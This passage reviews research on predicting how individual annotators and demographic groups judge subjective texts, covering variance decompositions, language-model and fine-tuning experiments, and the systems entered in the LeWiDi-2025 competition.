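Attributes can improve predictions only to the extent that people's judgements vary with them. Hu and Collier measured this in ten datasets of text judgements, using a regression that gives each text its own average rating and adds a fixed effect for each annotator attribute. Attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. The table shows how the variation divides in five of these datasets and in an American election survey.

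| Judgement | Explained by the text | Explained by attributes | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | 29% | 3% | 68% |
| Irony | 20% | 9% | 71% |
| Social acceptability | 34% | 10% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| Vote for president | – | 72% | 28% |

The toxicity dataset also records attitudes and habits, and the election survey records political attitudes, so those two figures don't measure demographics alone. But the regression probably understates what attributes could contribute. It adds a fixed amount for each attribute, so it misses effects that appear only for certain combinations of attributes or certain texts.

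Wang and colleagues compared annotators who had judged the same text in DICES, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and D3CODE, a collection of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. No single attribute explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two annotators gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same demographic group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

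### Why averaging makes a small shift visible

Wang and colleagues code each judgement *y* as 1 (offensive) or 0 (not offensive), so their split into a baseline, a demographic shift and a residual becomes

*y* = *c* + *δ* + *ε*

Here *c* is the share of people in a broad pool who would call the text offensive, *c* + *δ* is the share among people with the annotator's demographic profile, and *ε* averages zero among those people.

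Suppose 30% of all people find a comment offensive, but 40% of people with Grace's profile do. Then *c* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1. If Grace calls the comment offensive, her residual is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and if she doesn't, it is −0.4. The variance of the residual, *σ*², is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24.

A model given the baseline but not the shift predicts 0.3 for Grace, and its expected squared error is 0.1² + 0.24 = 0.25. A model also given the shift predicts 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.24. Knowing exactly how Grace's group differs from everyone else therefore removes 4% of the error.

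Now suppose the model has to predict the average judgement of *n* people with this profile. If their residuals are independent, the sum of the residuals has variance *nσ*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *σ*²/*n*. Writing *m* for the model's average prediction, *ȳ* for the actual average and *p* for *c* + *δ*, the expected error is

E[(*m* − *ȳ*)²] = E[(*m* − *p*)²] + *σ*²/*n*

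There is no cross term, because the residuals average zero and don't depend on the predictions. In the example:

| People averaged | Error without the shift | Error with the shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 96 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 80% |

The shift contributes 0.01 in every row, while the noise around it shrinks. The noise shrinks this much only if people's residuals are independent. If many people in a group share an influence that the dataset doesn't record, such as living in the same city, their residuals are correlated and averaging removes less of the noise.

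### Results for individuals, groups and populations

To test this, Wang and colleagues had language models state a baseline between 0 and 1, then a shift of −1, 0 or +1, and finally a yes-or-no verdict for one annotator. One version gave the model only the text and left out the shift. Another added the annotator's profile. A third also asked the model to reason about how people with that profile might read this particular text. They prompted nine models. They also trained four smaller ones, first on example reasoning by Claude Sonnet 5 and then with a reward for correct verdicts.

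In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive judgements and its accuracy on inoffensive ones, so guessing scores 0.5. For groups and populations, the table gives the squared error of the averaged verdicts, where lower is better.

| | Text only | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, balanced accuracy, prompted | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
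| Individuals, balanced accuracy, trained | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, squared error, prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, squared error, trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Populations, squared error, prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Populations, squared error, trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that tests on individuals obscure a real demographic signal. This fits the results for groups, but it can't explain why the gains are largest for whole populations. The baseline is already the average over everyone, in which the shifts of different groups cancel out.

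Part of the gain in population estimates probably comes from how the test works. A model that sees only the text gives every annotator the same verdict, so its average is 0 or 1. If 40% of annotators find a comment offensive, its squared error is at least 0.16. Profiles make the verdicts vary, so the average can fall between 0 and 1, even if the variation has nothing to do with how real groups differ. The text-only models could estimate the population much better than their verdicts suggest. The baselines they stated when prompted had a squared error of 0.065, about half the lowest error from averaged verdicts.

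Profiles also improved the stated baselines, even though a baseline shouldn't depend on who the annotator is. The error for each text fell from 0.065 to 0.050 when the researchers averaged over annotators. Wang and colleagues found that text-only models predicted near-unanimity too often. They put the share of offended people below 0.1 for 37% of texts, compared with 26% for models that reasoned about a profile and 17% in the real data. Mentioning a particular kind of reader seems to make a model predict more disagreement. Averaging many slightly different estimates also cancels some errors. BERT, a much older and smaller language model, had a baseline error of 0.029 after training on individual labels without demographics, and between 0.028 and 0.030 with them. Profiles may therefore not improve the baselines of a model that has learned to output the share directly.

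### What reasoning adds

The stated shifts test more directly whether models know how groups differ. Models given a profile but not told to reason about it answered "no shift" for the vast majority of judgements. When models were told to reason, their average shifts better matched groups' real tendencies in both direction and ranking.

Reasoning can also pick up effects that depend on the text. In D3CODE, Japanese annotators are less likely than others to call texts offensive, but a model correctly predicted that one of them would object to a post on a historically sensitive subject. But among groups whose reaction to a text differed strongly from their usual tendency, prompted models predicted the direction correctly less than four percentage points more often than chance, and trained models did no better than chance. The reasoning sometimes relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women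 are more easily offended.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' stated baselines and shifts on POPQUORN and recorded how the verdicts changed. For individuals, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that reasoned about profiles had an F1 of 0.46 with its own values, 0.56 with correct values and 0.40 with values from a random other text. The stated values therefore influence the verdict, but only loosely. The "correct" shift records whether the annotator departed from the majority, so together with the baseline it reveals the answer, and a model that followed both would score close to 1.

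Replacing only the baseline mostly had the expected effect, but replacing only the shift did not. In three of four cases, random shifts produced better individual predictions than the model's own shifts. Reasoning helps models describe the general tendencies of groups, but these results give little reason to trust it to predict a particular annotator's judgements.

### 1,400 ways to divide one dataset

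Even if demographics help only a little on average, they may help more under some conditions. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for these conditions in 50,070 comments that 11,143 annotators had labelled "hateful", "unclear" or "not hateful". They randomly split the data 1,400 times, so that no test comment or test annotator appeared in training. For each split, they trained a small classifier with and without the annotators' attributes, using five random seeds. They repeated the procedure without the "unclear" labels.

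They measured performance by AUC, which for two labels is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen hateful case higher than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows how the gain from attributes correlates with properties of the division.

| Property of the division | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among training annotators | −0.32 | −0.89 |
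| Disagreement among test annotators | +0.26 | +0.01 |
| Share of "unclear" labels in the test | +0.26 | – |
| Number of training comments | +0.24 | +0.70 |
| Demographic combinations in the test that also occur in training | +0.16 | +0.08 |

Cai and Zafarani derive four favourable conditions from these correlations: little disagreement in the training data but much in the test data, labels fine enough to record uncertainty, plenty of training data, and test annotators whose combinations of attributes also appear in training. Most of these are intuitive, since attributes can't improve a prediction for a comment that everybody judges alike, and dropping the "unclear" label removes most of the disagreement.

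The benefit of low disagreement in training is harder to explain. Cai and Zafarani suggest that it gives the model a more stable signal, but comments on which everyone agrees can't teach a model how groups differ. Together, the two kinds of disagreement, the amount of training data and the demographic overlap account for only 19% of the variation in the gain with three labels. A developer also can't know how much future annotators will disagree.

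The researchers ran a stricter test on two of the divisions. In one, the test comments were much more contested than the training comments, and in the other both were mostly uncontested. They tried both the real attributes and attributes shuffled between annotators. Shuffling keeps the number of people in each group but breaks the link between a person's attributes and their labels. They used the small classifier and BERTweet, a language model for tweets that they fine-tuned on the data.

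| Test comments and model | Text only | Shuffled attributes | Real attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, small classifier | 64.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Contested, BERTweet | 78.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Uncontested, small classifier | 92.3 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Uncontested, BERTweet | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

The gain of 1.3 points in the top row is good evidence that attributes carry some information about people in general. Shuffled attributes didn't produce it, and the annotators were new to the model, so it couldn't have used attributes to identify individuals. But the same row shows that this information improves prediction only slightly. On the same contested comments, switching to BERTweet improved the text-only result by 13 points, and the gain from attributes then fell to 0.2 points.

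### Using attributes only when the text is unclear

Since attributes helped mainly with contested comments, Cai and Zafarani built a model that relies on them mainly when the text leaves it uncertain. A text-only model first produces a raw score for each label, *z*<sub>text</sub>, and converts the scores into probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* for the *K* labels. A second network reads the text and the attributes and proposes a correction *r* to the scores. The size of the correction depends on the text-only model's uncertainty *u*:

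*u* = −(Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*) / ln *K*

*α* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*u* − *τ*)/*T*</sup>)

*z* = *z*<sub>text</sub> + *αr*

The uncertainty *u* is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one label and 1 when it assigns equal probability to every label. The gate *α* rises from near 0 to near 1 as *u* passes the threshold *τ*, and a smaller *T* makes the rise steeper.

With BERTweet on the hate speech data, the best settings were *τ* = 0.55 and *T* = 0.08. If the text-only probability of "hateful" is 50%, *u* is 1 and the gate is almost fully open. If the second network's adjustment, before gating, lowers the score for "hateful" by 1 relative to the other label, the probability falls from 50% to 27%. At a text-only probability of 95%, *u* is 0.29 and the gate is about 0.04, so the same adjustment changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

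On the hate speech data, where all test annotators were new, the gated model raised AUC from 87.1 to 87.4 for BERTweet and from 86.9 to 87.0 for a version of RoBERTa trained to detect toxicity. The gains on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings were much larger, from 71.6 to 75.7 for BERTweet and from 71.7 to 73.7 for RoBERTa. But POPQUORN's test annotators had also supplied training data, so part of the improvement may come from recognising individuals. POPQUORN also has few comments to train on, which makes the text-only models weaker and easier to improve.

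The gate contributes little. When Cai and Zafarani removed it from BERTweet but kept the separate correction, AUC on the hate speech data rose slightly to 87.5, while macro-F1 fell from 77.3 to 76.9. Keeping the correction separate from the text-only prediction seems to matter more than deciding when to apply it. Adding attributes to the input in the ordinary way raised BERTweet's score by 0.15 points and lowered the RoBERTa model's by 0.11.

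### Training on how groups answer surveys

Some purposes only require a prediction about a group. A polling organisation, for example, may want a rough idea of how people in the southern United States will answer a question before paying for a survey. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) trained models for this purpose on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. The models learned to reproduce the full distribution of answers to each question for each of 22 groups, defined by demographic, economic or political traits.

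The tests used Pew surveys about other topics and the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. On the Pew questions, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106 with fine-tuning for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.138 to 0.094 for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion. Predicting an even split over all answers gives 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents gives about 0.031.

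A model could achieve much of this by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To test whether it also used the group label, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one level of education with the real answers of people at another. The fine-tuned model's error was larger when the two levels were further apart, and so was the difference between the real groups' answers. Prompting the original model didn't produce this pattern. The training data contained only two of the six education levels, so the model had learned something about education that carried over to new groups. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't find this kind of generalisation for individuals on the annotator split. Survey distributions are easier to predict, because each one averages over many respondents and the questions concern social issues on which groups often differ.

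Group predictions can also improve without the model learning anything about groups. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) left 15 models unchanged and corrected their output with a simple regression. If a model tends to predict 60% for answers that only 25% of people choose, the regression lowers such predictions, and the corrected shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. This raised the average match with three surveys by 16 points, on a scale where 100 means identical distributions. One to ten example distributions were often enough to get most of the benefit.

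Naming the group in the prompt raised the five main models' score by only about one point, from 80.1 to 81.1 when they stated percentages directly and from 85.1 to 86.2 after the correction. The correction applied the same regression to all groups. Without the group in the prompt, it raised the score for Western Africa from 80.6 to 89.4 but lowered the score for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. A better average match is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes between groups, unless the researchers also swap or remove the group labels, as Suh and colleagues did.

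### When the text concerns the annotator's own group

A demographic attribute should matter most when the text is about it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5, and White participants rated it 3.59. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, so a random Black participant would rate these posts higher than a random White participant about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the same posts.

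Beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race did. Sap and colleagues measured agreement with statements that deny racial inequality or express resentment towards minorities. This agreement had a correlation of −0.51 with the offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts, which corresponds to 26% of the variation between participants. Race accounts for about 1%, given the sizes of the two groups. So even on a subject chosen to bring out racial differences, race predicts little about an individual's rating, and some of its predictive power may reflect differences in belief.

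The direction of an effect can also depend on the text. Participants with more racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less toxic but posts in African American English more toxic. The two effects would partly cancel out when averaged over both kinds of post, and a model that learned one fixed shift for each person would miss them. This may be one reason attributes explain so little in datasets of miscellaneous comments.

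### Personal taste and inconsistency

The residual contains both Grace's lasting opinion and the noise in her ratings, and a model can learn only the opinion. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people to judge the same text twice.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people who spoke German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again at least two weeks later, half of them in the other language. Participants repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, while two different people agreed 64.2% of the time. Changing the language made no clear difference. The most consistent participant repeated 92% of their labels and the least consistent only 20%. Tossing a coin would give about 50%, so the least consistent participant may have confused the options. Without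 that participant, the average would be 77%.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 between a person's two sets of labels and 0.29 between different people. For labels like these, kappa behaves approximately like a correlation, so these values give a rough breakdown of the variation. About 29% comes from the texts, since different people share it. Another 20% comes from stable differences between people, since it is the extra agreement when the same person labels the texts again. The remaining 51% is inconsistency. If POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings divide in a similar way, the 3% that attributes explain is about a seventh of the variation due to stable differences between people.

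The 74.5% repeat rate also limits the accuracy of any prediction, to a ceiling somewhere between 74.5% and 85%. Suppose a person has an 85% chance of giving their usual label to each text. They repeat themselves with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, but a model that always predicts the usual label is right 85% of the time. Alternatively, the person may always give the same label to 49% of the texts and toss a coin for the others. The repeat rate is the same, but the best possible accuracy is then only 74.5%.

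By the same reasoning, the agreement between people implies that a text-only model's best possible accuracy is between 64% and 77%. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over the texts, perfect knowledge of every annotator would raise the best possible accuracy from 77% to 85%. A model that predicts individuals with 80% accuracy on such a task may be doing very well.

A second experiment produced similar figures. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. For offensive language, people repeated their own labels 74% of the time and agreed with each other 68%. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people may be more consistent on ordinary ones. The researchers classed only 18% of the offensive-language texts as ones where people disagreed with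 each other but stuck to their own views, and 30% as ones where they did neither. Both experiments are small, and neither used a five-point scale like POPQUORN's, on which exact repetition is probably rarer.

Some inconsistency is error that people recognise when they look again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own explanations. Removing the labels they no longer defended raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50, so part of the apparent difference of opinion was error. But a review is also a judgement that the person might not repeat. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which analyses the same reviews, leaves this instability in the residual because the data contain only one review of each label. Separating lasting opinions from passing ones more precisely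 would require several repeated judgements from each person, which few datasets contain.

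## Predicting a person from their own past judgements

A person's earlier judgements are the most direct evidence of the lasting opinions that demographic attributes mostly miss. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, several teams used different methods to predict the same annotators' judgements of the same texts, so comparing their results is a good way to see how much earlier judgements help.

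### The 2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues supplied four datasets. In the irony dataset, crowdworkers judged whether Reddit and Twitter replies in nine languages were ironic. In the sarcasm dataset, people rated responses to imagined situations from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6. In one example, someone called Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi", which four annotators rated 1, 3, 1 and 2. The paraphrase dataset contains pairs of questions that annotators scored, such as the two about aliens in the first section. The inference dataset comes from *VariErr NLI*, covered in the previous section. Its annotators labelled whether a statement follows from its context, contradicts it or does neither, and could choose more than one label. The paraphrase and inference annotators also wrote a short explanation for every judgement.

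| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 18,778 | 7,036 | 500 | 500 |
| Annotators | 506 | 872 | 4 | 4 |
| Average training judgements per annotator | 120 | 29 | 400 | 361 |
| Texts in the final test | 3,756 | 704 | 50 | 50 |

Everyone in the test data also appears in the training data, so the competition uses a text split. Leonardelli and colleagues list the lack of new people among its limitations.

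Teams could predict each annotator's label, the label distribution for each text, or both. For individual labels, the score on irony is the error rate. On inference, each of the three labels counts as a separate yes-or-no question, so a system that predicts "contradicts" for someone who chose "follows" gets two of the three wrong. On sarcasm and paraphrase, the score is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the range of the scale.

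For distributions, the sarcasm and paraphrase tasks use the Wasserstein distance, while the irony and inference tasks use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. If 40% of annotators call a reply ironic and a system predicts 60%, the Manhattan distance is 0.2 for "ironic" plus 0.2 for "not ironic", or 0.4.

The organisers compared the entries with random guessing and with always guessing the most common label. They deliberately kept these baselines weak to avoid discouraging people from entering. But neither baseline uses the text, so a system can beat both without learning anything about individuals.

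### How the winning system works

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes Opt-ICL, the overall winner of both tasks. The system is built on Gemma 3, Google's 12-billion-parameter base model, and makes a separate prediction for every annotator of every text.

The prompt begins with the task and the annotator's demographic attributes. Then come the annotator's own past judgements, chosen at random, as many as fit into 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is about 16 judgements for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference. The new text comes last. Shortened and reworded, a paraphrase prompt looks like this:

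> Score from −5 to 5 how closely the two questions paraphrase each other, and briefly explain the score.
>
> Annotator: Ann1, male, 26, Chinese, master's student
>
> What should new staff know before starting at Exact Sciences? / What should new staff know before starting at Garmin?
> Score: −1 (the companies are different)
>
> Who are the heroes of everyday life? / What was everyday life like under Nazi rule?
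> Score: −5 (the topics are different)
>
> What does "sandiaga" mean? / What does "yaani" mean?
> Score:

Ann1's real answer was −1. The example about the two companies is a good clue because it shows that Ann1 is lenient with questions that have the same form but ask about different things. Another annotator might consider such pairs completely unrelated.

The model goes through two rounds of training before it sees any of these prompts. The first, Spectrum Tuning, covered in an earlier section, trains it to predict a source's next answer from several earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tune it on the competition's training data in the same format. Each training sequence contains only one annotator's judgements, and the model learns to predict each judgement from the text and the judgements before it, so it practises picking up a person's habits from a few examples.

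To make a prediction, the system calculates the probability of each possible label. For irony, it submits the more probable label. For the two rating scales, it submits the median, because that minimises the expected distance from the person's actual rating. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 40%, 15%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 0% to sarcasm ratings 1 to 6. Guessing 1, the most probable rating, would be off by 1.4 points on average, while guessing 2, the median, would be off by 1.2.

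To predict a label distribution, the system averages the probabilities for the annotators who judged the text. If three people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 of calling a reply ironic, the predicted share is 50%. For sarcasm and inference, the system mixes this average with the average of the single answers because the mix worked better in development. On irony, the Manhattan distance was 0.422, so the predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the organisers' baseline. The teams in second and third place also built their distributions from individual predictions.

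### What each part of the system contributes

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system one at a time and measured how well it still predicted individuals. Lower numbers are better.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographic attributes | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past judgement in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
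| No training on the competition's data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Neither, with a 1-billion-parameter model | 0.341 | 0.219 | 0.308 | 0.429 |
| Neither, with a 27-billion-parameter model | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
| Always the commonest label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

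On irony, the winning system had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. That is only 8.5% fewer errors, but no other entry did significantly better than this baseline. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because people contradict themselves. In the hate speech experiment in the previous section, the lowest possible error rate was between 15% and 25.5%. If irony is similar, the winning system achieved between a sixth and a little under half of the possible improvement.

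The distance fell much more on sarcasm, by 35%, from more than one point on the six-point scale to less than one. But the version with a single past judgement had already achieved about two thirds of this gain, mostly from the text itself and general patterns in how people respond to it. The rest of the person's history accounts for the remaining third, compared with about 60% of the far smaller gain on irony.

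Removing demographic attributes made a significant difference only on the irony dataset, and the difference was small. That dataset records annotators' ethnicity and country of birth, among other attributes, while the sarcasm dataset records only age and gender. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, another team that fine-tuned a RoBERTa model also gained most from nationality and ethnicity. However, that team's error of 0.311 on irony was statistically no better than guessing the most common label.

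By an oversight, only the paraphrase dataset's prompts included annotator IDs, and these did not fully make up for missing past judgements. The model trained on about 400 judgements by each of the four people, with their IDs attached, but its error still rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt contained only one past judgement. IDs helped a great deal in *Beyond Demographics*. They probably helped less here because Opt-ICL's training sequences were full of the annotator's other judgements, so the model had little need to learn what an ID stood for.

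Among the untrained models, larger ones usually did better. But on the two big datasets, irony and sarcasm, the trained 12-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 27-billion-parameter one. Neither round of training made a significant difference on paraphrase or inference, but those datasets have only 50 test texts each, too few to detect small effects.

### The small model that won on paraphrase and inference

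*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) describes a model, based on a compact relative of BERT, that took first place on both of the datasets with four annotators. The model turns the text into one vector and the annotator's attributes into another, joins the two and predicts a label. It trains on each annotator's judgement of a text as a separate example. On the paraphrase dataset its distance was 0.080, compared with 0.119 for Opt-ICL. On the inference dataset its error rate was 0.124, about half that of the next best entry.

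Nguyen and Dang attribute their result to the small number of annotators and to the explanations. With only four annotators, a few attributes are enough to tell them apart, and the training data contain hundreds of judgements by each. The system also appends the annotator's explanation to the text, and an explanation such as "The companies are different" reveals much of the answer. Nguyen and Dang don't state whether the test inputs included explanations. If they did, the model was inferring each judgement from its justification, which is easier than predicting it without one and impossible for a judgement nobody has made yet.

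The size of the lead makes this plausible. If the system and the annotators each choose one label per text, an error rate of 0.124 means about 81% of the labels are right. In the 2026 experiments described below, a model with 235 billion parameters got at most 66% right on the same dataset without seeing the explanation for the new judgement.

The method did poorly on the other two datasets, which have hundreds of annotators and no explanations. On irony its error was 0.319, slightly worse than always guessing the most common label, and on sarcasm it did not differ significantly from that baseline. When Nguyen and Dang predicted the distribution of sarcasm ratings, adding annotator attributes made the result slightly worse (0.86 against 0.835). They suspect that filling in missing attributes with default values added noise.

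Predicting a label distribution doesn't require modelling individual annotators. In *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) tied for first place at predicting distributions on the inference task with a system that ignores who the annotators are. A language model writes 128 explanations for the possible labels, and the system groups those that imply each other and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign that people will disagree. Its Manhattan distance of 0.31 was not significantly worse than twinhter's 0.23.

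### Choosing which judgements to show

Ignatev and colleagues came second overall with DeMeVa, which predicted individual judgements without training a model. It put ten of an annotator's past judgements into a prompt for GPT-4o. Most annotators had made many more than ten, so the researchers compared two ways of choosing which to include.

One way looks for texts similar to the new one. It adds examples one at a time, each time picking the text with the highest value of

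0.7 × (similarity to the new text) − 0.3 × (similarity to the closest example already chosen)

The subtraction keeps near-duplicates from filling the prompt. The other method ignores the new text and keeps the labels in the same proportions as in the annotator's whole record, so the prompt for someone who gives a rating of 1 half the time contains about five examples rated 1.

Choosing examples with similar texts or with representative labels made little difference to predicting individuals. Similar texts gave a slightly lower error on irony (0.294 against 0.300), representative labels gave a slightly lower one on sarcasm (0.172 against 0.175), and the other two datasets showed differences of about 0.01. Adding the annotator's explanations to the examples lowered the error by 0.01 or 0.02. The choice of model mattered much more. On irony, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an error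 of at least 0.392, worse than guessing the most common label. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak support for some of the nine languages.

The models seem to be able to pick up an individual's scoring habits from ten examples. One paraphrase annotator, Ann3, often scored unrelated questions 0, where the others gave negative scores. The models reproduced this habit, and never predicted 0 for Ann1 or Ann2, who rarely used it. They were worse at predicting disagreement about texts that look straightforward. In one exchange, a post recalls the days when the rupee was made of silver and someone replies "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, but the models tended to predict that everyone would agree about texts like this.

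### Training a model to answer like one annotator and not another

If a model learns people's habits, training it directly on those habits may help. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce annotators' labels and explanations together, using the paraphrase and inference datasets.

They first tested whether a classifier could tell the four annotators of each dataset apart. In the inference dataset, it identified the right annotator 57% of the time from one label and explanation, where chance is 25%, and 96% of the time when it averaged 50 responses by the same person. The paraphrase annotators were easier to tell apart, with 88% accuracy from one response and 100% from ten.

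The researchers fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter for each annotator on that person's responses. They then continued with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), a form of DPO. For each text, it takes the target annotator's response *z*<sup>+</sup> and another annotator's response *z*<sup>−</sup>, and adjusts the model to reduce

−ln *σ*(*β*[*r*(*z*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*z*<sup>−</sup>)]), where *r*(*z*) = ln(*π*(*z*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*z*))

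Here *σ*(*x*) is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), *π*(*z*) is the probability the model now gives to a response, *π*<sub>0</sub>(*z*) is the probability it gave before CAPO, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with *r* as the reward. But the winning response is the one more typical of the target annotator, and the losing one is an equally valid answer by somebody else. The model therefore learns from the disagreement between annotators that blurs a pooled reward.

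The two responses in a pair must have the same label in the inference task, or scores at most one point apart in the paraphrase task, so the model learns mainly from differences between explanations. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. "Recognised" is how often another language model, shown all four annotators' real responses to a text, matched the output to the right person.

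| Method | Inference labels correct | Inference, recognised | Paraphrase, average error in points | Paraphrase, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID only, no training | 47% | 24% | 2.45 | 24% |
| 50 past judgements in the prompt | 54% | 27% | 1.70 | 46% |
| Fine-tuning | 64% | 30% | 1.48 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning, then CAPO | 63% | 33% | 1.49 | 56% |

CAPO makes the output more recognisable as a particular person's but doesn't improve the prediction of that person's label. This is unsurprising when the paired responses have the same or nearly the same label. Allowing pairs with different labels didn't help, and lowered accuracy on inference to 58%. The large improvement in label prediction comes from ordinary fine-tuning on hundreds of the person's judgements.

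A much larger model can make up for the lack of fine-tuning. With 50 past judgements in the prompt, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters also got 64% of inference labels right and had an average paraphrase error of 1.48 points. Adding a written summary of the annotator's habits (covered in the next section) improved these figures to 66% and 1.42 points.

### How many judgements a person has to supply

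The competition didn't test new people, but the results of models that weren't trained on the annotators' judgements are indirect evidence of how well such predictions might work. Given ten examples, GPT-4o had a distance of 0.172 on sarcasm and 0.294 on irony, close to the winner's 0.156 and 0.289. So a strong model given ten of a new person's judgements might predict that person's other judgements nearly as well as the best trained system did for known annotators. GPT-4o's original training data may have included the irony and sarcasm datasets, since both were already public, but the examples also worked well on the paraphrase dataset, which was new.

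Chen and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt for the small Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of labels or exact scores that the model predicted correctly.

| Examples | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 47 | 46 | 53 | 46 | 53 | 55 | 53 | 57 | 54 |
| Paraphrase | 29 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 41 | 38 | 40 | 37 | 41 |

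With about 400 test judgements per dataset, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points, so most of the ups and downs are noise. On paraphrase, three examples provided most of the gain and the next 47 added little. On inference, accuracy rose slowly, if at all. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) reports a similar plateau for five annotators who interpreted the values expressed in texts. With the most informative prompts, F1 was highest at ten examples for four annotators and at five for the other, and it was lower at 15 than at ten for all of them.

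Diminishing returns are what one would expect if models mostly learn how lenient a person is. Suppose leniency varies between people with variance *τ*², and everything else that makes a person's judgement differ from the average for the text has variance *s*². Then *n* past judgements remove a share

*nτ*² / (*nτ*² + *s*²)

of the uncertainty about the person's leniency. The previous section's breakdown of hate speech labels attributed about 20% of the variation to stable differences between people and 51% to inconsistency. If all the stable differences were differences in leniency, one judgement would remove 28% of the uncertainty, five would remove 66%, ten would remove 80% and 30 would remove 92%.

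Opinions that vary by subject take more examples to learn. Ten ratings of insults aimed at politicians may be enough to tell that Grace is lenient, but they are little help in predicting how she would react to a joke about her religion. Examples picked at random from her past ratings will often be about other subjects, and a small record may contain no relevant ones.

Methods that give each person their own parameters need more data, as *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2024) also points out. CAPO has the same limitation, and Chen and colleagues describe handling new annotators with few examples as an unsolved problem. A shared adapter that received annotator IDs would be easier to maintain, but its output was much harder to recognise as a particular person's.

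The examples in a prompt also teach a model about the task, including how people in general use the scale, so some of the gain from the first three paraphrase judgements may not depend on who made them. Giving the model the same number of judgements by a different annotator would separate the two effects. Opt-ICL's results come closest to such a test, because the model had already been trained on the task. Increasing the number of past judgements from one to about 29 still reduced the distance on sarcasm from 0.185 to 0.156, and most of that improvement probably comes from information about the person.

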